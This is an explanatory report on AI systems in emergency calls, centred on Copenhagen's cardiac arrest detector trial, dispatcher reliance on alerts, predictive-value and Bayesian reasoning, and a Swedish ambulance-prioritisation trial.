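# AI in emergency calls: what callers and dispatchers are told, and when dispatchers can trust it

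## What AI does in an emergency call, and what each person can see

Emergency dispatchers answer calls to a number such as 911 in the United States or 112 in much of Europe, question the caller, and send ambulances, fire crews or police. Some centres divide these jobs among several people, and the one on the phone matters most here. The caller is often a bystander. In an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest, the patient's heart stops pumping and they are unresponsive, so someone else has to call.

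Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The share actually using AI is lower, because the figure includes centres that are only evaluating it. The systems also do very different jobs, so telling a dispatcher or caller only that "AI is involved" in a call gives them little information.

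### From the first ring to the ambulance

In Copenhagen, a call to 112 goes first to the police, who bring a medical dispatcher onto the line. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues timed this handover at about 15 seconds in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). The medical dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic with six weeks of dispatch training, asks what happened and whether the patient is conscious and breathing. A dispatcher who suspects a cardiac arrest sends an ambulance and a doctor, and meanwhile coaches the caller through chest compressions.

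All this takes time, and each minute without resuscitation cuts the chance of survival by roughly 10%, according to Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. When dispatchers handled cardiac arrests without AI alerts, they recognized the arrest 1.7 minutes into the call on average and gave the first instructions for compressions at 2.5 minutes.

AI can enter this sequence at several points. An automated voice can answer the call before any person does. While the dispatcher and caller are talking, software can transcribe the conversation, translate it or flag a suspected emergency. It can also review the recording afterwards. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the city's fire department at first used AI only for this kind of review, to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. A review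 after the call comes too late to change what that caller receives, but the other four roles can affect the call while it is still going on.

### Four roles

Seattle has since moved to live calls, where AI now listens and alerts the dispatcher. Software from the Danish company Corti processes every 911 medical call to the fire department. Since December 2023 it has shown the dispatcher a pop-up when a call looks suitable for a nurse line, a call centre in Texas that handles minor medical complaints. The caller hears an ordinary conversation and, if transferred to a nurse, cannot know whether a pop-up came first. An alert for cardiac arrest suggests a faster response, but Seattle's alerts suggest a slower one, so a false alert can delay an ambulance that the patient needs. In September KIRO 7's *'Humans must be in the loop'* (2026) described the city council's scrutiny of the pop-ups. By November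 experts were calling on the department to suspend live use until it had completed a public evaluation, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

When software translates a call, the dispatcher depends on it to know what the caller is saying. *Smarter, faster, safer*, a Police1 trade article with a promotional tone, describes how dispatchers in Delaware County, Pennsylvania, use a platform called Prepared, which displays a running transcript with automatic translation. The dispatcher reads English while hearing a language he or she may not understand. New Orleans has used translation in one direction only, for the first moments of a call until a human interpreter joins, according to the city's 911 director in *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. A caller would notice little of this, because the caller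 hears no machine translation. Two-way translation, which New Orleans planned to add, would be much more noticeable.

Prepared also transcribes the call and, within seconds of its start, fills in a summary of the incident from the transcript. Dispatchers in Snohomish County, Washington, use a similar assistant, Cora, from the Seattle start-up Aurelian. It can log notes and addresses and suggest questions suited to the type of emergency, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, the centre's director compared it to an assistant that ticks off the information the dispatcher has collected. Cora doesn't speak on the call, so the most a caller could notice is a question that the dispatcher might otherwise have forgotten.

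Aurelian's other product, Ava, does speak to callers. It answers non-emergency lines, where people report noise or a badly parked car, and has handled more than 220,000 such calls for Snohomish County since 2024. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reported that an AI call taker, also called Ava, handled more than 35,000 calls within months at Lake County 911 in Indiana. Callers to these automated lines can notice a good deal. Gaul, in *Residents weigh benefits and concerns of AI assistant for non-emergency calls*, describes a reporter's test call in Wisconsin in which the voice introduced itself as "an automated AI assistant for the non-emergency line". The dispatcher may see nothing until the software hands the call over. But in Brown County, also in Wisconsin, staff follow all the automated calls in real time and receive a transcript with each transfer,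 according to Goska, in *Brown County dispatch employs AI to answer non-emergency calls*.

Snohomish and Brown counties both keep 911 calls for human dispatchers, but people with emergencies sometimes ring the non-emergency number. In a demonstration in KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026), a caller reports following a drunk driver, and Ava marks the call as a potential emergency and offers a transfer to a dispatcher. How long the caller waits for a person depends on how well the software makes that judgement. New Orleans has gone further and let AI sort 911 calls about road accidents when every dispatcher is busy, particularly calls from the area of an incident that the centre already knows about.

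Researchers are also working on an AI voice for use during the emergency itself. Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*, by a co-leader of the project, describes an AI coach for chest compressions. Raters compared its instructions with those human dispatchers gave in past 911 calls, without knowing which were which, and rated the AI higher on every comparison. Because the calls were already over, the study could measure the quality of the instructions but not whether a frightened bystander would have followed them.

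### How the Copenhagen detector worked

Copenhagen's cardiac arrest detector performs the first role, listening and alerting, and researchers have documented it far more fully than any of the commercial products above. The city's emergency medical service wanted it because dispatchers were failing to identify about a quarter of cardiac arrests. These make up about 1% of calls, and each of the roughly 65 dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 a year. The service put the detector into routine use in autumn 2020, after a randomised trial in which its alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest. Zicari and colleagues, outside experts working with the service's researchers, then assessed whether the detector was trustworthy.

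A start-up company trained the software on recordings of emergency calls from 2014. During a live call, the software broke the sound down into its frequencies, and a neural network turned the result into Danish text. A separate classifier used the text to estimate the probability that the call concerned a cardiac arrest. It updated the estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. Once the probability exceeded a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen.

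The head of the project gave Zicari and colleagues an example. The dispatcher asks whether the patient is unconscious and the caller says yes, which raises the probability. The caller then mentions blue lips, which raises it further, enough to set off the alert.

The model analyzed only the words spoken in the call. An earlier version had also used background sound because some patients gasp after their heart has stopped. This "agonal" breathing is a strong sign of cardiac arrest, but a bystander can mistake it for normal breathing. Passing buses and chairs dragged across a floor sounded similar and caused many false alerts, so the developers made the model ignore background noise. The words it analyzed included the dispatcher's own. A dispatcher who already suspects a cardiac arrest asks questions about one, and the conversation may then start to resemble a cardiac arrest call, both to the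 classifier's designers and in its output. An alert at that point partly reflects the dispatcher's own suspicion.

The dispatcher's screen showed either an alert or nothing. The alert came without reasons, so the dispatcher could not tell whether the mention of blue lips or some other phrase had triggered it. A system whose users cannot see how it reached an output is called a black box. This one was a black box to its assessors too, because the company did not disclose the model's details. The published descriptions of the alert also do not mention a confidence level. If they are complete, a call that barely crossed the threshold would have looked the same as one far above it.

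A blank screen was even harder to interpret, because the system never displayed "no cardiac arrest". A blank could mean that the probability had stayed below the threshold, that the software had failed to process the speech, as sometimes happened with callers who spoke a foreign language or a heavy dialect, or that the servers were down. During the 16-month trial, Blomberg and colleagues lost about a quarter of all calls (57,081 of 226,130) to downtime, and unless an alert appeared, the dispatcher did not know whether the model was running.

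The caller had no way to tell that software was listening. At most, the caller might have heard questions about consciousness and breathing twice, because the trial team told dispatchers to repeat them after seeing an alert.

### Three measures of a detector

Three figures describe how well such a detector performs, and they can differ widely for the same system. Suppose that a centre takes 1,010 calls, of which 10 are cardiac arrests, and that a detector produces these results:

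| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| No alert | 2 | 980 | 982 |
| Total | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of calls without the condition that it leaves unflagged, here 980 of 1,000, or 98%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 of 28, or about 29%.

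The dispatcher lives with the last of these. Someone looking at an alert does not know which column the call belongs to, and in this example seven alerts in ten are false even though the detector is right about 98% of the harmless calls. The reason is that harmless calls are so numerous that a small error rate among them yields more alerts than all the real cases together. If p is the share of calls that are cardiac arrests, then

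positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

With half as many cardiac arrests in the example and the same detector, the share of alerts that are true would drop to 4 in 24, or 17%. The Copenhagen detector's share was similar, at 17.8%, with a sensitivity of 85.0%, a specificity of 97.4% and cardiac arrests in 0.7% of calls.

Developers can lower the alert threshold to catch more cardiac arrests, but this also sets off more false alerts. The Copenhagen team chose to favour sensitivity because it judged a missed cardiac arrest far more harmful than a needless alert, though it also worried that too many false alerts would damage the system's credibility and tie up ambulances. Zicari and colleagues found no justification for the exact balance the team chose.

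### How much of this researchers have tested on live calls

AI does very little in emergency calls, at least in published studies. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched six databases for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, and 18 met their criteria. Thirteen of the 18 were retrospective. Eleven of these built a model from past records and tested it on data from the same source. None of the 11 tested its model on independent data or checked calibration, which means whether the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The other two looked back at how cardiac arrest detectors had performed after centres had begun using them.

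Another three used simulated calls or written scenarios. Only two were randomised trials, the one in Copenhagen and one of a tool that helped rank patients by risk when ambulances were scarce. The second trial found a modest improvement in prioritisation, from 62.5% correct to 68.3%, but Lee and colleagues judged the trial at high risk of bias.

Four studies examined systems used in real dispatch centres, all for detecting cardiac arrest or ranking patients. The review contains no live test of a translation tool, a call summary or an AI voice. It excluded conference papers and preprints, where much AI research first appears, so such tests may exist elsewhere. Still, a centre that buys one of these products today, and even more so the dispatcher who uses it, has little peer-reviewed evidence about how it will perform on the centre's own calls.

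This raises the question of what the dispatcher and the caller should each be told about the system's part in a call. A second question is whether a probability, a reason for the output or a known error rate lets a dispatcher with only seconds to decide distinguish a correct output from a faulty one.

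## Following an alert and trusting it rightly: the Copenhagen trial

The Copenhagen detector flagged more cardiac arrests than the city's dispatchers recognized, yet in the randomised trial the dispatchers did hardly any better on calls where they could see its alerts. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that "it appears that dispatchers did not comply with alerts". *Using natural language processing in facilitating pre-hospital telephone triage of emergency calls* (Gormley, Lockhart and Isaac, 2022) is among the papers that have since repeated this explanation. It may be partly right, but the trial's design also gave the alerts little chance to help. Whether dispatchers should have complied is a separate question.

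### Trust, compliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish trust from compliance. Trust is an attitude, such as a dispatcher's expectation that the detector's alerts will help, while compliance is the act of doing what an alert advises, whether or not the advice is right. In *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust guides how much people rely on a machine but does not fully determine it, since other factors such as workload also matter. They wanted designers to aim for appropriate reliance and not simply for more trust. For a dispatcher, that means following the detector when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

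Any of these can occur without the others. A dispatcher may think highly of the detector and still miss an alert while typing an address. Another may think it useless but send an ambulance at every alert because the centre's rules require it. A third may be just as sceptical but ask again about the patient's breathing after each alert and act on the answer, and so follow the true alerts and dismiss most of the false ones.

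In the earlier example, the detector raised 28 alerts, 8 of them true. An obedient dispatcher acts on all 28, reaches all 8 patients and sends 20 needless ambulances. A skilful one acts on the 8 true alerts and 2 false ones, a compliance rate of 36%. A dispatcher who picked 10 alerts at random would have the same compliance rate but would reach only about 3 of the 8 patients, so the rate alone is not enough to distinguish skill from chance. If only the true alerts are counted, the obedient and skilful dispatchers get the same score, because both act on all 8. The Copenhagen team looked only at true alerts in its main analysis.

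### What the recorded calls promised

Hopes for the detector came from its results on recorded calls. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, compared the model's output on 108,607 calls from 2014 with what the dispatchers had done at the time. Of these, 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The model detected 84.1% of the arrests and the dispatchers 72.5%. The model also recognized arrests faster, in a median of 44 seconds against 54, but its specificity was lower (97.3% against 98.8%). According to Zicari and colleagues, the model was often only slightly faster than the dispatcher, but in some calls it was faster by minutes.

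The dispatchers in those recordings never saw an alert. The study compared the model with the dispatchers, so it could not show what a dispatcher would do with the model's help. The value of that help depends less on how many arrests the model detects in total than on how many of them the dispatcher would have missed or recognized later. An alert about an arrest that the dispatcher has already recognized adds nothing, even though it counts towards the model's sensitivity.

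### The trial on live calls

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Beforehand, the lead investigator presented the detector at four staff meetings, with an hour's training at each. The software then showed every alert for a month, so that most dispatchers would see one before the trial began. During that month, the investigator was at the centre to answer questions. Dispatchers had also helped to design the alert in workshops.

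After that month, a random draw decided for each flagged call whether the alert appeared on the screen or stayed hidden. The draw assigned calls, not dispatchers, so the same dispatcher might see an alert on one flagged call but not the next. The software also recorded when each hidden alert would have appeared, so the team could time both groups of calls from the same point.

Published accounts differ on what dispatchers were supposed to do when they saw an alert. According to Blomberg and colleagues, they could ignore it, but if they followed it they were to send an ambulance and a doctor's car immediately. Zicari and colleagues write that dispatchers were told to repeat the questions about consciousness and breathing. Sending help at once is compliance in the strict sense, while repeating the questions is a check on the alert that takes some time before the dispatcher can decide.

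The software processed 169,049 calls, and the team randomised 5,242 of those it had flagged. They then excluded 4,588, including 4,283 for which the national cardiac arrest registry showed no arrest. They excluded the other 305 for other reasons, such as someone having started compressions before the call. That left 654 confirmed arrests for the main analysis.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
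| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to the alert | 1.39 min | 1.33 min |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Calls with compression instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to those instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the main outcome, Blomberg and colleagues report P = .15, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if the alerts had no effect.

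The paper contains some small errors. The passage on recognition times swaps the two groups' counts from the main result, assigning the 304 recognized arrests to the group with alerts and the 296 to the group without. The results table gives the recognition rate with alerts as 93.7%, but the text gives 93.1%, which matches 296 of 318. A standard chi-squared test on the counts in the text yields a P value of about .23 instead of .15. The result is still null, but anyone reusing the figures should start from the raw counts.

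The trial did confirm that the model worked. Its sensitivity across the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests in the calls it processed was 85.0%, well above the dispatchers' 77.5%. Many models get worse when they move from old data to live use, but this one performed almost the same as it had on the 2014 recordings, without any retraining.

### How far the dispatchers ignored the alerts

With alerts on the screen, dispatchers missed 22 of 318 arrests. They reached the same conclusion as the alert in the other 93% of these calls, though not necessarily because of it. If they had acted on every true alert, they would also have caught those 22. That would have mattered greatly to the patients, but 22 calls are few cases on which to base a general claim that dispatchers did not comply.

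Even some of the 22 may not have been mistakes. Zicari and colleagues mention patients who collapsed during the call, and others who had no symptoms when the model predicted a cardiac arrest but were in arrest when the ambulance arrived. The registry records such a case as a confirmed arrest, even though a dispatcher who overruled the alert may have judged the patient's condition correctly at the time.

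The low number of misses follows from how calls entered the trial. Only calls that the model had flagged were eligible, and dispatchers recognized 90.5% of those arrests with the alert hidden. Zicari and colleagues report that the dispatchers and the model missed the same patients, although the model missed fewer. If the model also flagged every arrest that the dispatchers recognized, they should have recognized 77.5 ÷ 85.0, or 91%, of the flagged arrests, which is almost exactly the rate in the group without alerts. Most of the arrests that dispatchers found hard to recognize never entered the comparison, because the model had missed them too.

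Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, calculating that they needed 712 calls to have a 95% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement in recognition. They based that figure of 10 points on the difference between the model and the dispatchers in the earlier study, which covered all arrests. On flagged calls alone, dispatchers already recognized 90.5% of arrests, so perfect compliance with the alerts could have added only 9.5 points.

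The trial therefore provides little evidence about smaller benefits. The observed gain was 2.6 points, and the counts give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. At the upper end, the alerts would have prevented about 70% of the misses that would otherwise have occurred, while at the lower end they would have done slight harm. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points would need roughly 1,750 confirmed arrests in each group, more than five times as many as this one had.

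The figures on speed support the team's interpretation better. Dispatchers who saw the alert were no faster, although they had room to improve. On average, they recognized the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden. Acting on each alert at once would have saved those 20 seconds, but dispatchers seem to have continued at their usual pace.

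Even here, the delay could have another cause. Dispatchers may have been following the protocol by repeating the questions about consciousness and breathing, as Zicari and colleagues describe, and 20 seconds is a plausible time for asking them and hearing the answers. Evaluators listened to the recordings to time recognition and the first instructions. They could use the same recordings to count how often dispatchers repeated the questions after an alert, but the paper doesn't report this.

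### The missing false alerts

The trial's main outcome excluded false alerts, which made sense because nobody can recognize a cardiac arrest that is not happening. But this left out half of appropriate reliance, which is dismissing alerts that are wrong. Dispatchers who believed every alert would have had the same recognition rate as those who believed only the correct ones. Even if the alerts had greatly improved recognition, it would still have been unclear whether dispatchers had used judgement or simply obeyed.

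Blomberg and colleagues report that 1,519 of the 4,283 excluded calls with false alerts received less than the full cardiac arrest response. In the other 64.5%, the dispatcher sent the full response although the patient was not in cardiac arrest, perhaps because the call sounded serious for some other reason. The team does not report these figures separately for visible and hidden alerts. If dispatchers had sent the full response more often when a false alert was visible, that would be evidence of over-reliance. Equal shares would suggest that false alerts did not sway them. Randomisation already created the two groups, so the team could publish this comparison without a new trial.

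### Rival explanations

The idea that dispatchers had little room to improve is the only explanation that can be tested directly with the trial's own data. The data support it for the number of arrests recognized, but not for the speed of recognition. The other explanations concern how dispatchers dealt with the alerts on their screens, and there is little evidence about this.

Distrust is the explanation most often suggested. Zicari and colleagues wondered whether the way the centre introduced the detector had put dispatchers off, since a tool presented as catching their failures might be less welcome than one presented as a chance to learn. Frequent false alerts could also reduce trust, as could the lack of any reason given for an alert. But neither account of the trial reports measuring dispatchers' trust. The fact that they acted no faster doesn't show that they distrusted the detector,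 because dispatchers who trusted it but didn't notice the alert would have acted no faster either.

It is just as uncertain whether the dispatchers noticed the alerts. The alert was conspicuous, but it competed for their attention with a distressed caller and the rest of the screen. The team stored the time of every alert but published nothing on whether dispatchers had seen it. Zicari and colleagues asked whether a sound would have conveyed the urgency better, and whether the dispatchers who helped design the alert had preferred a version that put little pressure on them. Testing the effect of the design would require showing different alerts to different dispatchers, but the trial used only one design.

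The trial team thought they should have trained the dispatchers more. An hour's session and a month of practice is not much for a condition so rare that a dispatcher might have met only one or two cases in that month. More teaching could increase compliance, but whether it would improve judgement depends on what dispatchers learn about the detector's mistakes. The centre had no structured way for ambulance crews to report what they had found, so a dispatcher who overruled an alert might never learn whether the decision had been right.

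Learning during the trial could also have hidden a benefit. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so anything they learned from the alerts, such as listening more carefully for certain answers, would also have helped them when the alert was hidden. The two groups would then have similar results even though the detector had improved dispatchers' performance in both. According to Emergency Medical Services Copenhagen's *machine learning cardiac arrest recognition*, the trial's registry entry, the team wanted to know whether any improvement came from the alerts or from dispatchers' increased focus on cardiac arrest. Randomly assigning calls cannot answer that, because greater focus would affect both groups. Answering it would require a comparison with dispatchers who had no detector.

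Dispatchers' overall sensitivity was 77.5% in the trial period, up from 72.5% in the 2014 recordings. This is consistent with a general improvement, but much else about the centre could have changed in the four years between. The later figure also includes calls on which the dispatchers saw alerts.

The server downtime is a less likely explanation. It was spread evenly across dispatchers and times of day, and the team extended the trial to make up for it. It may still have given dispatchers a reason to expect little from the detector, though nobody checked this.

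### Live tests since 2021

The Copenhagen detector was already in routine use when the trial's results appeared. Blomberg's group later studied the calls from the trial period that the model had misjudged, but not how dispatchers responded to the model (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023, *When the machine is wrong*). Lee and colleagues found no second randomised trial of a cardiac arrest alert, and another scoping review, *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, also describes only one.

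Pilots in France and Italy do not fill the gap. Corti's software listened to live calls there in 2018 and 2019, and *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) wrote with Corti staff, credits it with reducing undetected arrests by 5.5 percentage points in France and 3.9 in Italy. But these figures come from running the model on recorded calls and comparing its output with the call-takers' performance, the same kind of comparison that the Copenhagen team had made before its trial. The French test set had only 232 calls, half of them cardiac arrests.

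Stroke detectors are at the same stage. In Denmark, *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) tested a model on past calls. The model found 63% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for call handlers, according to NeuroNews' *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers in identifying stroke*. In Norway, *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) combined call transcripts with patients' hospital and prescription records. Its model detected 81.0% of strokes, including 9 of 14 that the emergency centre had missed. Neither study gave dispatchers the model's output during the call. Given the Copenhagen trial's result, a higher detection rate on recordings is weak evidence that dispatchers will detect more strokes.

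The most informative later test is the other randomised trial in the review by Lee and colleagues, which tested a tool for ranking patients. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran at two Swedish dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024. When an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting, the person assigning ambulances could press a button to compare them. In half of the cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. In the rest, the software calculated the risks but hid them. Either way, the person conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls before deciding.

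These dispatchers clearly used the advice. They sent the ambulance to the patient the model chose in 80.9% of the 660 cases where they saw the advice and 54.0% of the 585 where it was hidden. This comparison isolates the effect of showing the advice much better than the Copenhagen recognition rates do, because dispatchers without the advice often chose someone else, which left room for it to change their decisions.

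The benefit was smaller than the change in behaviour. The researchers judged the decisions by an early warning score based on the vital signs that ambulance crews measured on arrival. The ambulance went first to the patient with the worst score, or to one tied for worst, in 68.3% of cases with the advice and 62.5% without it. Picking a patient at random would have achieved 55.7%. The improvement only just reached statistical significance (P = .047), and Spangler and colleagues caution that even using a different random seed to fill in missing vital signs could change whether it was significant.

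The dispatchers also seemed to value the tool. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because someone had run another with the same patients before sending an ambulance. In 200 of these, the advice had initially been hidden, and Spangler and colleagues suspect that dispatchers were trying again in the hope of seeing it. Compliance showed no clear trend over the years. Decisions made without advice did not improve over time, so there was no sign of the carry-over that the Copenhagen team worried about.

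All this makes it hard to treat the Copenhagen result as proof that dispatchers resist AI. However, advice was easier to fit into the Swedish task. The dispatchers asked for it, and every patient was already due to get an ambulance. There was also time to talk to a colleague, since the median time from the comparison to sending the ambulance was more than three minutes without the advice. A cardiac arrest alert arrives unrequested in the middle of a conversation and calls for action within seconds. The Swedish trial differed from the Copenhagen trial in all these ways at once, so it cannot show which difference matters most.

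The trial does, however, help show whether dispatchers relied on the model appropriately, because the researchers could judge its choice even when dispatchers overruled it. Had dispatchers always followed the advice, the patient with the worst score would have come first in 72.2% of cases instead of 68.3%. Dispatchers overruled the model in about 19% of cases, so in those cases its choice would have put that patient first about 20 percentage points more often than theirs did. The researchers made this comparison only after the trial, and dispatchers may have had good reasons that vital signs do not capture.

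They also did not follow the advice more selectively when the screen showed how confident the model was. They accepted 81.7% of its high-confidence choices and 80.3% of its low-confidence ones, although the high-confidence choices were right considerably more often.

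## How much an uncertain alert should count

More than four in five of the Copenhagen detector's alerts were false. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) confirm in *To explain or not to explain?* that the screen showed no confidence level, so dispatchers could not tell a strong alert from a weak one. Dispatchers in that position have to decide how much an alert should raise their suspicion of cardiac arrest, and how much suspicion is enough to act on.

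### What an alert does to the odds

The detector processed 169,049 calls during the trial, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest. At a sensitivity of 85.0%, it would flag about 944 of those. At a specificity of 97.4%, it would also flag 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366. About 18% of the resulting 5,310 alerts would be true. The detector flagged 5,847 calls in the trial, and Blomberg and colleagues put the specificity at 97.1% in their later paper on its errors, so the share of true alerts may have been closer to 16%. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

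The 18% describes an average flagged call, but a dispatcher is talking to a particular caller and usually has some suspicion already. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

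likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.85 ÷ 0.026 ≈ 33

An alert is about 33 times as likely on a cardiac arrest call as on any other call. When no alert appears, the corresponding ratio is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, or about 0.15, which lowers the odds of cardiac arrest.

| Probability before | After an alert | After a blank screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (average call) | 18% | 0.1% |
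| 5% | 63% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 89% | 3.7% |

The 5% and 20% are only illustrations. The 5% might represent a caller who reports a collapse, and the 20% a caller who also says the patient doesn't respond. After the same alert, the answer is still "probably not" in the first row but becomes "almost certainly" in the third.

The last column assumes that the dispatcher knows the software is running. In Copenhagen, dispatchers did not know this, and the servers were down for about a quarter of calls. A blank screen there should therefore have lowered a dispatcher's suspicion from 20% to only about 8.5%.

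### Counting the same words twice

The middle column makes alerts look more informative than they are because it counts an alert as new evidence, even though the detector used only the conversation that the dispatcher was also hearing.

Suppose a caller says that the patient is unconscious and has blue lips, and the dispatcher therefore puts the chance of a cardiac arrest at 20%. The same words then set off the alert. If they set it off on every such call, whether or not the patient is in arrest, the alert adds nothing and the chance remains 20%. If instead the detector flags 98% of the arrests and 70% of the rest among calls with those words, the likelihood ratio is 98 ÷ 70, or 1.4, and the alert raises the chance from 20% to 26%. The table would have given 89%.

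The dispatcher therefore needs the ratio for calls that sound like the present one, which shrinks as the dispatcher and the detector rely on the same cues. In Copenhagen, the overlap in cues seems to have been large. Dispatchers missed about 250 of the 1,110 arrests. Blomberg and colleagues analysed 654 of the roughly 944 arrests that the detector flagged. Dispatchers missed 54 of these, 22 with the alert on the screen and 32 with it hidden. Scaling up to all 944 gives about 78. By this rough estimate, the detector caught between a fifth and just under a third of the arrests that dispatchers missed, although it caught 85% of arrests overall.

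This kind of overlap limits human-AI teams in general. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) tested a model of such teams on thousands of pairs, each made up of a person and an image classifier. About 30% of the pairs did better together than either member did alone, and whether a pair did so depended on how closely their judgements were correlated.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a theoretical result by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez that when a person knows things the model doesn't, the model's probabilities are trustworthy only if they are right at each level of the person's own confidence, as well as on average. An 18% probability of an arrest that is correct across all flagged calls could be far too high for the calls in which the dispatcher, having heard everything, finds no sign of one.

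### When a usually wrong alert is worth following

Even a low probability can justify acting if a miss is bad enough. Let p be the probability of a cardiac arrest, C(miss) the cost of failing to act on a real one, and C(false alarm) the cost of acting when there is none. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and not acting has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

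p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for following an alert is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The average alert has an 18% chance of being true, which is far above that threshold and would be high enough even if a miss were only five times as bad. The rule suits someone who wants the least harm on average and has a reliable probability to use. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that calibrated probabilities are the right form of information for such a person.

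Emergency services already act on suspicions that usually prove wrong. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study at the Oslo dispatch centre in which only 16% of the dispatchers' own suspicions of stroke were correct. Most of the 15 dispatchers interviewed there for the 2024 paper thought it acceptable to send too many ambulances to avoid sending too few. One recalled a supervisor saying that nobody gets credit for not dispatching an ambulance.

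One difficulty with the rule is deciding whose harm to count. A missed stroke can bring a complaint against the dispatcher, while the harm from a needless ambulance falls on another patient, who waits longer. That harm is small on a quiet night and large when no ambulance is free, so the right threshold changes from hour to hour, but the detector uses a preset one.

The harm from a miss is also hard to state. According to Zicari and colleagues, fewer than 10% of patients generally survive an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest, so many of the missed patients would have died anyway. The harm is the chance of survival lost before the ambulance crew finds out what is wrong. After a false alarm, prolonged chest compressions can break the ribs of someone who doesn't need them, though Zicari and colleagues think a conscious patient would soon fight back. The ratio of 50 is an illustration, and nobody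 measured it in Copenhagen.

How strongly a dispatcher needs to suspect an arrest before acting on an alert also depends on the action. Asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing takes perhaps 20 seconds, so it needs much less suspicion than sending an ambulance and a doctor. The caller's answer also gives the dispatcher new evidence, though it can mislead. In the later error study, Blomberg and colleagues found that callers had reported normal breathing in 28% of the arrests that the detector missed.

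### The price of following every alert

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones. The dispatchers would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to the 1,519 calls with false alerts that had received a lesser response, raising the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

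The 2.7% increase amounts to 1,573 additional responses, of which only 54, or 3.4%, would have gone to a patient in cardiac arrest. That is about 28 ambulances sent to other patients for each one sent to an arrest. The share is much lower than 18% because dispatchers were already recognizing most of the arrests behind the true alerts. Obeying an alert changes the response only on calls where the dispatcher would otherwise have done less, and on those calls the alerts were rarely right.

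At a cost ratio of 50, full compliance still passes the test, because 3.4% is above the 2% threshold. At a ratio of 20, the threshold rises to 4.8% and full compliance fails, although the average alert, at 18%, would still seem well worth following. The break-even ratio is about 28. A centre that used the 18% figure to justify following every alert would overestimate the benefit about fivefold.

The comparison is rough, and some of what it leaves out favours the alerts. Acting at once would also have saved about 20 seconds on the arrests that dispatchers did recognize. Some of the ambulances sent on false alerts would still have been needed. In the error study, callers had described the patient as unconscious in 28% of the false alerts, and many such patients need urgent help for another reason. Another 13% of false alerts concerned people with irreversible signs of death. The total of 57,968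 includes only ambulances sent with lights and sirens, so some of the additional 1,519 may have replaced a slower response that the patient was getting anyway.

### Forty alerts in sixteen months

Full compliance would also require dispatchers to keep responding to alerts that are mostly wrong. People who see many false alerts tend to respond to later ones more slowly or not at all, so they may ignore true alerts too. Zicari and colleagues listed this tendency, called alert fatigue, among the detector's risks.

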